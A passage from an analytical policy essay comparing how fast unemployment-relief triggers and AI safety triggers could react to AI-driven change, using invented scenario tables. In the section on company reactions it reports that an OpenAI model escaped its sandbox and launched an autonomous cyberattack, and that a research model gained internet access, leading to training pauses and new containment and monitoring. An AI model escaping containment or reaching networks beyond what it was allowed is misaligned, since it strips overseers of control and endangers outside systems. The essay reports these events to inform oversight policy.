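|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured unemployment rate | 5% | At least 120% of the average | 13 | Yes |
| Insured unemployment rate | 6% | None | 13 | No |
| Total unemployment rate | 6.5% | At least 110% of the lower year | 13 | No |
| Total unemployment rate | 8% | At least 110% of the lower year | 20 | No |

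The total unemployment rate is the familiar headline rate, averaged over three months. The insured unemployment rate is the number of people drawing regular benefits divided by the number of jobs that unemployment insurance covers, averaged over 13 weeks.

The only compulsory trigger is very hard to reach because most unemployed people do not draw benefits. Only 28% did in 2018. At that share, even if the insurance covered every job, total unemployment would have to reach about 15% for the insured unemployment rate to reach the required 5%. More of the unemployed qualify in a recession, so the real figure is lower, but nearly every activation between 2008 and 2013 came through the optional triggers. Two states with the same unemployment rate can therefore treat their workers differently if only one has adopted an optional trigger.

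Even the optional triggers are slow. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber point out in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* that national unemployment did not pass 6.5% until October 2008, ten months into the recession. Congress acted sooner than the automatic rule and had been paying emergency benefits since July.

### The Sahm rule

In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a faster signal that reacts to a rise in unemployment and ignores its level. It goes off when

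average rate over the last three months − lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months ≥ 0.5 points.

Sahm designed the Sahm rule to trigger automatic payments to households at the start of a recession. Congress has never adopted it for that purpose, as the libertarian magazine Reason notes with approval.

The rule has a good record. The Wikipedia article *Sahm rule* says that it works for recessions back to the 1950s, and Daniel (2024), in *This recession indicator is flashing red*, calls it historically accurate. But in July 2024 unemployment reached 4.3%, up from a low of 3.4% in April 2023, according to *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024), a briefing by Congress's research service (CRS). The three-month average was 4.13%, which was 0.53 percentage points above its earlier low of 3.60% and triggered the rule. No recession followed, and according to DatasetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained*,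 the committee that dates US recessions had declared none for 2024 or 2025 by April 2026.

Two things went wrong. BLS rounds the unemployment rate to one decimal place, and the financial commentator Mike Shedlock calculated that the unrounded reading was 0.49, just under the threshold. More importantly, immigration had added many people to the labour force. A new immigrant who is looking for work raises the unemployment rate even though nobody has lost a job. Fortune (2024) reported that Sahm had warned of this before the rule was triggered.

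Low immigration could now cause the opposite error. With net immigration close to zero, the economist Dean Baker told Xinhua (*U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026), 47,000 new jobs a month are enough by most estimates to keep unemployment from rising. A slowdown in hiring that would have set off the rule in 2024 might not do so today. Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez have built a version of the rule that also uses job vacancies. It usually gives an earlier signal and works for recessions back to 1930.

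### One path through both rules

In this invented example, unemployment has been 4.0% for two years, both nationally and in one state. From January of year 1 it rises by 0.2 percentage points a month, reaches 9.0% in January of year 3, and stays there because the lost jobs do not come back. The state has adopted all the optional triggers.

| Data for | Unemployment, % | Three-month average, % | Sahm reading, points | Result | Takes effect |
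|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, year 1 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.4 | None | – |
| April, year 1 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 0.6 | Sahm rule goes on | Early May, year 1 |
| February, year 2 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 2.4 | Extended Benefits add 13 weeks | Early April, year 2 |
| September, year 2 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 2.4 | Extended Benefits add 20 weeks | Early November, year 2 |
| December, year 3 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.4 | Sahm rule goes off | Early January, year 4 |
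| October, year 4 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 | Extended Benefits end | Early December, year 4 |

The Sahm rule triggers 11 months before Extended Benefits do. Regular benefits cover the first 26 weeks without a trigger, so the earlier date matters only to workers who would use up those benefits before Extended Benefits begin. Someone who loses a job in mid-January of year 1 draws regular benefits until mid-July and then gets nothing for almost nine months, while someone who loses a job in mid-October has no gap. To prevent a gap, this kind of relief must therefore start within about six months of the layoff, and a threshold of 6.5% is reached too late for everyone who lost a job in the first nine months of the rise.

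A sudden rise in unemployment is easier to handle. If the rate rose by a percentage point every month, the Sahm rule would trigger in early March of year 1 and Extended Benefits in early June, before anyone laid off in January had run out of regular benefits. The existing trigger is too slow for gradual job losses, which AI may well cause if firms adopt it unevenly.

The end of the table is more worrying than the beginning, because Extended Benefits stop in December of year 4 with unemployment still at 9%. They stop because 9.0% is less than 110% of the 8.2% average two years earlier. The programme can therefore end benefits when unemployment stops rising, even if it is still high. The Sahm rule has the same weakness and switches off even sooner, but Sahm built it to detect the start of a recession, so a payment scheme would need a separate rule for when to stop. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese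 propose dropping the comparison with past years and adding more weeks of benefits at 9% and 10% unemployment, up to 73 weeks in all. Dropping the comparison is probably the most important change for dealing with a lasting fall in the demand for labour.

Anthropic's second tier would never begin on this path. If unemployment instead kept rising at the same pace, it would reach 10% in June of year 3, more than two years after the Sahm rule was triggered.

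### Is earlier always better?

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues simulated how 18 designs for an automatic trigger would have worked in the labour market of 2001–2015. Some used the Sahm rule to start extra benefits for six months, after which each state's unemployment rate determined how long they lasted. Others used the unemployment rate alone, for instance providing 26 extra weeks of benefits at 6.5%, 39 at 7.5% and 52 at 8.5%.

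Researchers found that the Sahm rule should use national figures. When the national rule was triggered, unemployment did not fall over the next six months in any state, and in about half of the cases it rose by at least a percentage point. State versions were often triggered just before unemployment levelled out or fell, partly because early estimates for single states are so inaccurate.

They also found that an early trigger pays more of its benefits while jobs are still fairly easy to find. For the same total cost, Congress's improvised extensions paid benefits in a weaker labour market than the automatic rules would have. This counts against the usual view that legislators always act too late, but the evidence covers only two recessions, and the economists warn that Congress may not time its extensions as well again.

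It is less clear how much harm a false alarm would do. Anthropic cites evidence that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work during the Great Recession and the pandemic. *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations*, a study of five decades of state rules, also finds that extensions have minimal effects when benefits already last a long time, as they did in the Great Recession. But it finds that extensions raise unemployment substantially when benefits start out shorter. An early trigger would usually extend benefits from 26 weeks, which is closer to the shorter starting point. So the research Anthropic relies on supports generous relief deep in a slump more strongly than relief at the first sign of one.

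### From the trigger to the payment

Without an automatic rule, Congress has to pass a law to provide relief. In 2008 that took about seven months from the start of the recession. The emergency programmes of 1991 and 2002 began only after the recessions had ended.

Temporary laws also expire. Emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012, and again at the start of 2021. Senator Bennet (2024) writes in a reform plan that one of the lapses after the Great Recession came when unemployment was nearly 10%. In January 2014, the maximum number of extra weeks available fell from 67 to zero. Because Congress timed its extensions well overall, preventing such gaps is a better argument for an automatic trigger than speed.

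The usual objection to an automatic rule is its cost. The Congressional Budget Office compares a bill with current law, which contains no emergency extensions, so the rule looks expensive. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues calculate that the rule would add almost nothing to what Congress ends up spending anyway.

Wyden's bill would have to pass first. In October, Blake considered that unlikely because Republicans controlled the Senate. Democrats take over Congress in January, which should help, but President Trump could veto the bill.

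Even with a law in place, states still have to pay out the money. More than 20 million Americans lost their jobs within a few weeks in the spring of 2020. The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence* reports that archaic computer systems delayed payments and limited lawmakers' options. For example, Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefit because many states could not have calculated a percentage of each worker's former pay. Anthropic adds that states took months to set up the emergency extensions and paid out billions of dollars improperly. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues that the problem has probably not gone away, since an outdated system attracts little attention while few people depend on it.

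A faster statistic would have helped very little in a shock like that one, because it was already widely known by late March 2020 that people were losing their jobs, weeks before the official rate showed it. When unemployment rises slowly, however, the threshold matters more than the time needed to program a computer. In the example above, the threshold accounts for 15 months of delay.

### What the unemployment rate misses

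In November 2026 US employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0% because the labour force shrank by 178,000 people. If all those people had kept looking for work without finding any, the rate would have been about 0.1 percentage points higher.

The same effect could be much larger if AI made people stop looking for work. Suppose 96 people in a labour force of 100 have jobs and the other four are looking. If AI eliminates five of the jobs and all five people look for new ones, nine out of 100 are unemployed, or 9%. If three of the five stop looking, six out of 97 are unemployed, or 6.2%. The same job losses would activate the 20-week extension in the first case and no extension in the second.

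People who move to worse-paid jobs do not raise the unemployment rate, and they get no unemployment benefit. Wage insurance would help them, and Anthropic sensibly puts it in the first tier of its policy proposals, which does not depend on a rise in unemployment. A US study found that wage insurance raised employment and paid for itself, but results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

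Young people who never get a first job are the hardest group to reach. So far there are too few of them to move the national unemployment rate noticeably. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains that workers need earnings spread over about 12 months to qualify for benefits, so most of these young people cannot claim them. Anthropic's framework includes a payment for new entrants who cannot find work, but places it in the second tier, so a graduate looking for a first job today would have to wait until about 10% of the labour force was unemployed. Wyden's "jobseeker's allowance", for people outside the normal system, has no such condition in Blake's account.

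In an interview with Fortune (2026), Sahm also worried that policymakers who respond only to signs of a recession will ignore people who cannot find work, because employers are hiring very little but not laying many people off. A trigger could combine unemployment with, say, the share of 22–27-year-olds who have jobs or the rate of hiring. Either combination would give more false alarms, but a small payment to young jobseekers would cost little if it turned out to be unnecessary.

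### Does it matter whether AI is the cause?

OpenAI's trigger would respond to displacement by AI in particular, so somebody would have to measure that displacement. Economists with the payroll records of millions of workers still disagree about how much of the fall in junior hiring is due to AI. If relief had to wait for them to agree, it could easily be years late.

Proving the cause of each job loss would be harder still. Searchlight's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* argues for expanding programmes that serve all workers. It compares OpenAI's idea of industry-specific help with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct programme with restrictive eligibility rules for people who lost jobs to foreign trade. The Argument adds that nobody knows which workers AI will displace. Ten years ago Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested that hospitals should stop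 training radiologists. A subsidy for radiologists would have gone to a profession that is now more popular than ever. Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also calls for protecting people who lose a job "for any reason".

There are reasons to care about the cause, though. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, distinguishes a short rise in unemployment, when workers mainly need income until they find another job, from a lasting shortage of jobs, when it makes less sense to worry about incentives to work. Anthropic makes a similar distinction, and warns that some measures that help in a temporary shock could do harm in a permanent one by tying income more closely to employment. Another reason is that the payroll taxes that fund regular unemployment benefits would bring in less just as claims rose. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss*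 warns that displacement could erode the finances of existing social insurance, and proposes separate insurance for people who lose their jobs to AI.

Most of these points concern how long the losses will last, which a government can observe without first determining what caused them. It could start ordinary benefits based on unemployment alone, then move to longer-term support if, for example, the number of people out of work for more than a year kept rising while output grew. That combination would be unusual in a recession. Deciding how much AI companies should pay does require some view of AI's role, but the government can borrow until it has worked that out. Wyden's bill partly takes this approach, since the 52 weeks depend only on the unemployment rate. It also offers up to 26 more weeks of support during retraining, but only to workers displaced by technology, whom officials would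 have to identify.

### What has to start before any trigger

Some measures take too long to work if they begin when unemployment rises. Anthropic's main example is investment accounts. The US government already opens these for children at birth, but they can hold only index funds. Anthropic would extend the accounts to young adults and workers in exposed occupations, and eventually to everyone of working age. It would also allow the accounts to hold shares in AI companies. People could withdraw money to retrain or move.

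Such accounts need time to grow. Suppose the goal is $50,000 per person and investments earn 5% a year after inflation. The required deposits are about $1,500 a year if they start 20 years before the money is needed, $4,000 a year if they start ten years before, and $15,900 a year if they start three years before. In the three-year case, nearly all of the money has to come from the deposits.

Waiting could also mean paying more for the shares. If AI companies tripled in value before unemployment crossed the threshold, the same deposit would buy a third as many shares, and the people who needed a stake in AI would have missed most of the gain. The shares could also fall, so a government that buys early is betting on AI's success. But that bet pays off in the scenario where workers are most likely to need the money.

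Anthropic accepts that the accounts would not help people who lose their jobs soon. At $1,500 a year, an account opened today would hold about $3,100 after two years. That is less than nine weeks of the average unemployment benefit in 2018.

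## How much warning do AI safety commitments need?

AI companies already have rules for tightening their safeguards based on what AI models can do. A company names a capability threshold, such as being able to help an amateur build a biological weapon. It tests its models for that ability and promises to have certain safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year.

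The warning a company needs is the time it takes to notice that a model has reached the threshold, plus the time to put the safeguards in place. A government without a suitable law also needs time to pass one.

### The thresholds for automating AI research

All three companies have a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic says one reason to focus on it is that automating AI research could by itself accelerate progress until all the other dangers develop very quickly. A company could cross this threshold without selling anything new, so economic statistics are unlikely to reflect it.

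The terms below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The Google DeepMind thresholds are the ones it set in September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | High: each researcher gains the equivalent of a skilled mid-career assistant. Critical: a superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Models have substantially accelerated AI progress, or could do all the work of any AI research team at Google for a similar cost |
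| Timing | Risk Report every 3–6 months, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks | Before releasing a frontier model, and for internal agents that are a large advance | At the first release of a frontier model, and when its abilities rise materially |
| What follows | Logging and monitoring of all critical development work, alignment tests, research on stronger security, outside review | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has defined adequate ones | Stronger protection of the model's weights, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |

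Anthropic's commitments are weaker than they used to be. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For automated research, its industry recommendations include security that could keep out the best-resourced states and strong evidence that the models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these alone, because if careful companies stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace.

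OpenAI's terms may change too. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

The timing of tests matters more as progress accelerates. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test its models every time their effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute is the computing used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. In an example from Anthropic, it grows ninefold a year at the normal pace of progress and 81-fold at double that pace. A sixfold increase would then take about ten months at the normal pace and five at double the pace. Tests tied to compute therefore become more frequent as research speeds up, unlike reports due every three to six months.

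None of the three policies has a macroeconomic trigger. The closest thing is the speed of AI progress, which appears in all three. As with a growth rate, someone has to measure it and compare it with an old trend. The companies set different thresholds, with Anthropic's at a doubling and OpenAI's Critical level at a fivefold acceleration.

Anthropic may already be close to its threshold. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, recently estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it has historically, as reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from the forecasting group AI Futures Project (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR would not be surprised by a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On the central estimate, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7).

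It is unclear whether this meets Anthropic's definition. Anthropic compares the current pace with the fastest it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, which is a stricter test than comparing it with the historical rate. METR's range also includes values well below and well above a doubling. A trigger based on research speed would avoid the delays in official statistics but would still have a recognition lag.

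Reports of how much work AI does are not a good substitute. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. Even if that amounts to a fourfold increase in labour, Anthropic points out that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Computing power for experiments may limit progress more than labour does.

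### Legal deadlines for reporting incidents

The companies' policies have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI. All three places now have deadlines for telling the authorities about serious incidents:

| Rules | Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
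| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The New York law takes effect in January 2027. Companies sign the EU code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act.

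Even the longest of these deadlines is half the time BEA takes to publish GDP. But the deadlines run only from when a company learns of an incident, and a model that has just become able to automate research may not have caused one. California comes closer to covering that case because it also requires large developers to submit summaries to the state, normally every three months, of their risk assessments for models they use internally.

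### How fast could AI capabilities grow?

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) models a feedback loop in which companies invest more in AI as it becomes more useful, AI takes over part of the work of improving chips and algorithms, and those improvements let it take over more. He measures how long it takes to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that a firm could profitably automate the task within a year if it made doing so a priority.

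His median estimate was about three years, with roughly a 25% chance of less than one year and a 20% chance of more than ten. These estimates describe what AI could do, and adoption would come later, so even a three-year takeoff might leave less than three years of visible economic change.

In one of Davidson's examples, world output doubles in 24 years, then in eight, two and one, which means annual growth of about 3%, then 9%, 41% and 100%. A government would have several years of growth at around 9% to recognise the change and react. But Davidson gives more than a 20% chance that one doubling will be over eight times as fast as the one before. After a 24-year doubling, that would mean a doubling in under three years, or growth of at least 26% a year, without a period of intermediate growth first.

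The AI Futures Project expects something faster. Its forecasters now all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their simpler methods and their main model give a range of dates:

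| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Main model, matched to METR's estimate of the current acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending how much each gain in benchmark scores speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

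Most of these methods are conservative in one respect, because they leave out any further acceleration from automation. However, much of the evidence comes from one company, and staff may overestimate how much AI helps them.

The forecasts have also been unstable. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had hardly changed. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%, and his model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be accelerating progress by 1.7 times or more in November. A trigger based on forecasts could therefore go from giving no warning to giving an urgent one within three months, mainly because of a single report, though it would still have reacted sooner than GDP.

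### How quickly have companies reacted?

OpenAI has paused training twice since the summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the first slowdown, announced on 18 August. The first was an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) describes what followed as an autonomous cyberattack. The second reason was early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

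OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that second suspicion on 1 September, making Astra the company's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI had slowed training two weeks before it was sure. This suggests that a company can respond within weeks of the first signs, at least if it is willing to act on preliminary evidence. The response included new monitoring, which adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin.

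The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, automatically stops a job if a model gets online, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

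So stopping takes seconds, but OpenAI needed 11 days in this case to make it safe enough to resume. Better safeguards can take longer. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

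Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Measured by how much it postpones danger, it is tiny. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, models the effect of this delay and of waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to improve the next one:

| Measure | Median delay to fully automated AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
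|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days in the same model, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic continues its other research and keeps finding better methods while the large training run is delayed. By contrast, a waiting period slows the research itself with each new model. Anthropic has promised to try the 14-day version. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes requiring a waiting period by law, initially of perhaps 60–90 days.

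But a six-week delay also provides time for security work, even if capabilities arrive almost on schedule. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. The relevant figure for a trigger is the time needed to prepare safeguards, and six weeks seems a reasonable lower estimate. Protection against the best foreign intelligence services would probably take much longer.

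Legislation is slower. California's SB 53 took about a year to go from introduction in January 2025 to taking effect, and New York's RAISE Act will have taken about 22 months.

### Three paths from the same starting month

The three invented paths below show how these delays compare with those in the economic data. All three start on 1 January of year 1, and AI inside the leading companies improves equally fast in each. They differ in how much of that improvement reaches the rest of the economy.

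- **Slightly faster growth:** GDP growth rises at once from 2% to 3% a year and stays there. Nobody loses a job.
- **Explosive growth:** GDP growth rises steadily from 2% to 10% a year over two years. Unemployment starts at 4% and rises by 0.2 percentage points a month.
- **Acceleration inside the labs:** companies use their best AI for their own research, on computers they already have. Growth stays at 2% and unemployment at 4%.

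The other assumptions are the same for every path:

- Before the change, productivity grows by 2% a year, and hours worked and the labour force of 170 million are constant.
- Quarterly growth in GDP and productivity, at an annual rate, has a standard deviation of 3 points. Agencies never revise their figures, and economists know the old trend and the date of the change.
- GDP or productivity gives a usable signal when its average growth since the start is two standard errors above trend. This gives about even odds of detection by the date shown.
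- Payrolls give a signal after falling by more than 130,000, the survey's margin of error, in two consecutive months. Unemployment gives one when it triggers the Sahm rule.
- The ten-year real interest rate starts at 3% and gives a signal at 6%. Investors learn about the change from GDP, and rates follow the Ramsey rule.
- AI progress inside the companies doubles on 1 January. A company needs six months to establish this and 30 days to publish it.
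- The point of no return comes at the end of year 2. That is slower than the AI Futures Project's forecasts and faster than Davidson's median.

| Source of the signal | Slightly faster growth | Explosive growth | Acceleration inside the labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payrolls | None | Early March, year 1 | None |
| Unemployment | None | Early May, year 1 | None |
| Productivity | May, year 10 | Early February, year 2 | None |
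| GDP | Late April, year 10 | Late July, year 2 | None |
| Real interest rate | None | Late July, year 2 | None |
| Company's published test of research speed | End of July, year 1 | End of July, year 1 | End of July, year 1 |

Now suppose relief takes two months to reach people under an existing law and seven months under a new one. Suppose also that a new AI safety law takes 12 months and a company's safeguards take six weeks. Relief has to start by mid-July of year 1, when workers laid off in mid-January run out of regular benefits. The next table shows when each response would be in place if the unemployment signal triggers relief and the GDP or productivity signal, whichever comes first, triggers the safety responses.

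| Response | Slightly faster growth | Explosive growth | Acceleration inside the labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief, existing law | Not needed | Early July, year 1: in time | Not needed |
| Relief, new law | Not needed | Early December, year 1: too late for people laid off before June | Not needed |
| New AI safety law, based on economic data | April, year 11: too late | Early February, year 3: too late | Never |
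| Company safeguards, based on economic data | June, year 10: too late | Late March, year 2: in time | Never |
| New AI safety law, based on company tests | End of July, year 2: in time | End of July, year 2: in time | End of July, year 2: in time |
| Company safeguards, based on company tests | Mid-August, year 1: in time | Mid-August, year 1: in time | Mid-August, year 1: in time |

Relief arrives only about a week before the first workers need it. If unemployment rose half as fast, the Sahm rule would trigger two months later and payments would miss the deadline by about seven weeks. Jobs would still fall by about 170,000 a month, enough for payroll data to give a signal in early March, but a counting error could hide it. In the year to March 2025, BLS overcounted job growth by about 75,000 a month. An error of that size would shrink the reported fall to 95,000, which is within the margin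 of error.

On the explosive path, productivity gives a signal almost six months before GDP because lost jobs reduce hours worked. A company might not trust that signal, because mass layoffs also raised productivity in 2020, and by February of year 2 the economy could look like one in which firms were simply cutting staff. If the company waited for GDP, its safeguards would be ready in mid-September of year 2, about three and a half months before the point of no return. By then, annual growth would be close to 9%.

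A new law would be about six weeks late if legislators acted on productivity data and seven months late if they waited for GDP data. Nearly all of this delay comes from the time it takes to pass a law. If a law already required stronger safeguards once growth crossed a threshold, companies would need only six weeks. For relief, having the law in place beforehand saves five months.

Interest rates might give earlier warning than the table shows. If investors foresaw explosive growth, they could push rates to 6% before the start of year 1, which would leave time for every response. But investors might not foresee it, or rates could fall, as they do in Maresca's 2026 model.

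The column for acceleration inside the labs is empty because of the assumption that nothing reaches the economy. Real companies are not that isolated, but one that kept a much better model to itself for some months would leave no distinct trace in the five economic series.

The company tests also make the generous assumption that recognising a doubling of progress takes six months. This is plausible, since Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and METR's estimate was available by early November. If recognition took a year, safeguards would still be ready by mid-February of year 2, but a new law would come a month too late. A company that judged the evidence differently, or chose not to publish it, would give outsiders no warning.

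The date of the point of no return matters most. If it came at the end of year 1, which is closer to what the AI Futures Project expects, neither GDP nor productivity would give a signal in time on any path. Company tests would leave four and a half months to spare for safeguards, but no time for a new law. If it came at the end of year 3, legislators on the explosive path could wait for a signal from GDP and have a law in force five months before the point of no return. On the path where growth rises by one point, they would still be more than six years from a reliable signal.

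## How could a better warning system be built?

On all three hypothetical paths, the only signal that came early enough for both a new AI safety law and company safeguards was a test of research speed inside the AI companies. A better system for safety triggers would therefore start by measuring how much AI research machines already do. Relief triggers mainly need more detailed figures on jobs and pay.

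### Measuring AI research itself

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that automated AI research could compress years of progress into months. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic helped write it.

The pace of AI progress depends heavily on r, the "returns to research effort". If r is 1.4, software quality grows in the long run by 1.4% for every 1% growth in research labour. Once AI does all the research, better software adds research labour, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals for two of them include values below 1.

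With the average of these estimates, and no limits on computing or data, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first four take just over a year, and by then progress is about three times as fast as at the start. After about 17 months it is more than ten times as fast. A yearly report could miss the whole tripling, so companies would have to report at least every quarter.

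The paper proposes detecting the start of such an acceleration by tracking the share of research contributions that AI makes and the pace of algorithmic progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 measures, several of which could be used in a safety trigger.

| Measure | Expected change as AI takes over research | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
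| Share of research contributions that AI makes | Rises | The company counts many trivial contributions |
| Computing needed to reach a given test score | Falls faster | Human researchers have good ideas |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Rises | Chips cost more, or training runs get larger |
| Share of computing used to run AI inside the company | Rises | Staff use AI for other work |
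| Number of human researchers | Falls | The company is short of money |

Computing's share of a company's research spending is a company-level version of Nordhaus's capital share. It should move long before the national figure, because AI research is a tiny part of the economy and may be among the first kinds of work that AI automates.

Lines of code are the easiest output to count, but they are a poor measure of useful work. METR (2026) points out that AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function, and that researchers now ask for code they would not have written themselves, which may be worth only 5–20% as much as normal code. Suppose a researcher used to write 100 lines a day and now produces 500, of which AI writes 400. If AI's code is twice as long as it needs to be, those 400 lines do the work of 200. If half of that work is worth only a tenth as much as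 normal code, AI's contribution falls to the equivalent of 110 lines. Adding the researcher's own 100 lines gives 210, so useful output has risen 2.1-fold while the line count has risen fivefold.

Research would speed up by even less, because experiments also need computing power. METR guesses that overall progress doubles when researchers become about 3.5 times as productive. If progress is proportional to productivity raised to a constant power, that power is about 0.55, so a 2.1-fold productivity gain would make research only about 1.5 times as fast (2.1^0.55 ≈ 1.5).

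### Should companies have to report it?

Outsiders cannot make these corrections, because companies use their newest systems internally first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. The think tank IFP reports that Anthropic's own benchmarking shows a faster trend since its Mythos models, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

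The companies' own evidence can be limited too. To judge whether its model could automate research for its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because most of its formal tests had become too easy to be informative, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

OpenAI has since published much more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August, and that experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown, which could explain some of the extra experiments. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

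Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring companies to submit standardised reports to government and independent auditors. OpenAI agrees that the law should require companies, including OpenAI, to track their progress publicly. The case for mandatory reporting is fairly strong. When reporting is voluntary, companies can choose the measures that make them look best, and nobody can add up or compare figures with different definitions. A company that reports honestly may also face restrictions that its rivals avoid.

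IFP wants companies to publish this information but opposes requiring it by law. It would require them to disclose only information about how they manage risk, including incidents and the rules they train models to follow. Existing state laws are weak even in this area. IFP says neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident.

Two federal bills would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from models that companies use internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report when an internal model has shown, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate AI research. Neither bill would supply the regular measurements that a trigger needs.

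Confidential reporting seems a reasonable compromise. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest governments could publish industry totals and keep each company's figures private. But the totals wouldn't show which company was accelerating, so officials would need the individual figures to act.

### Better figures on jobs and pay

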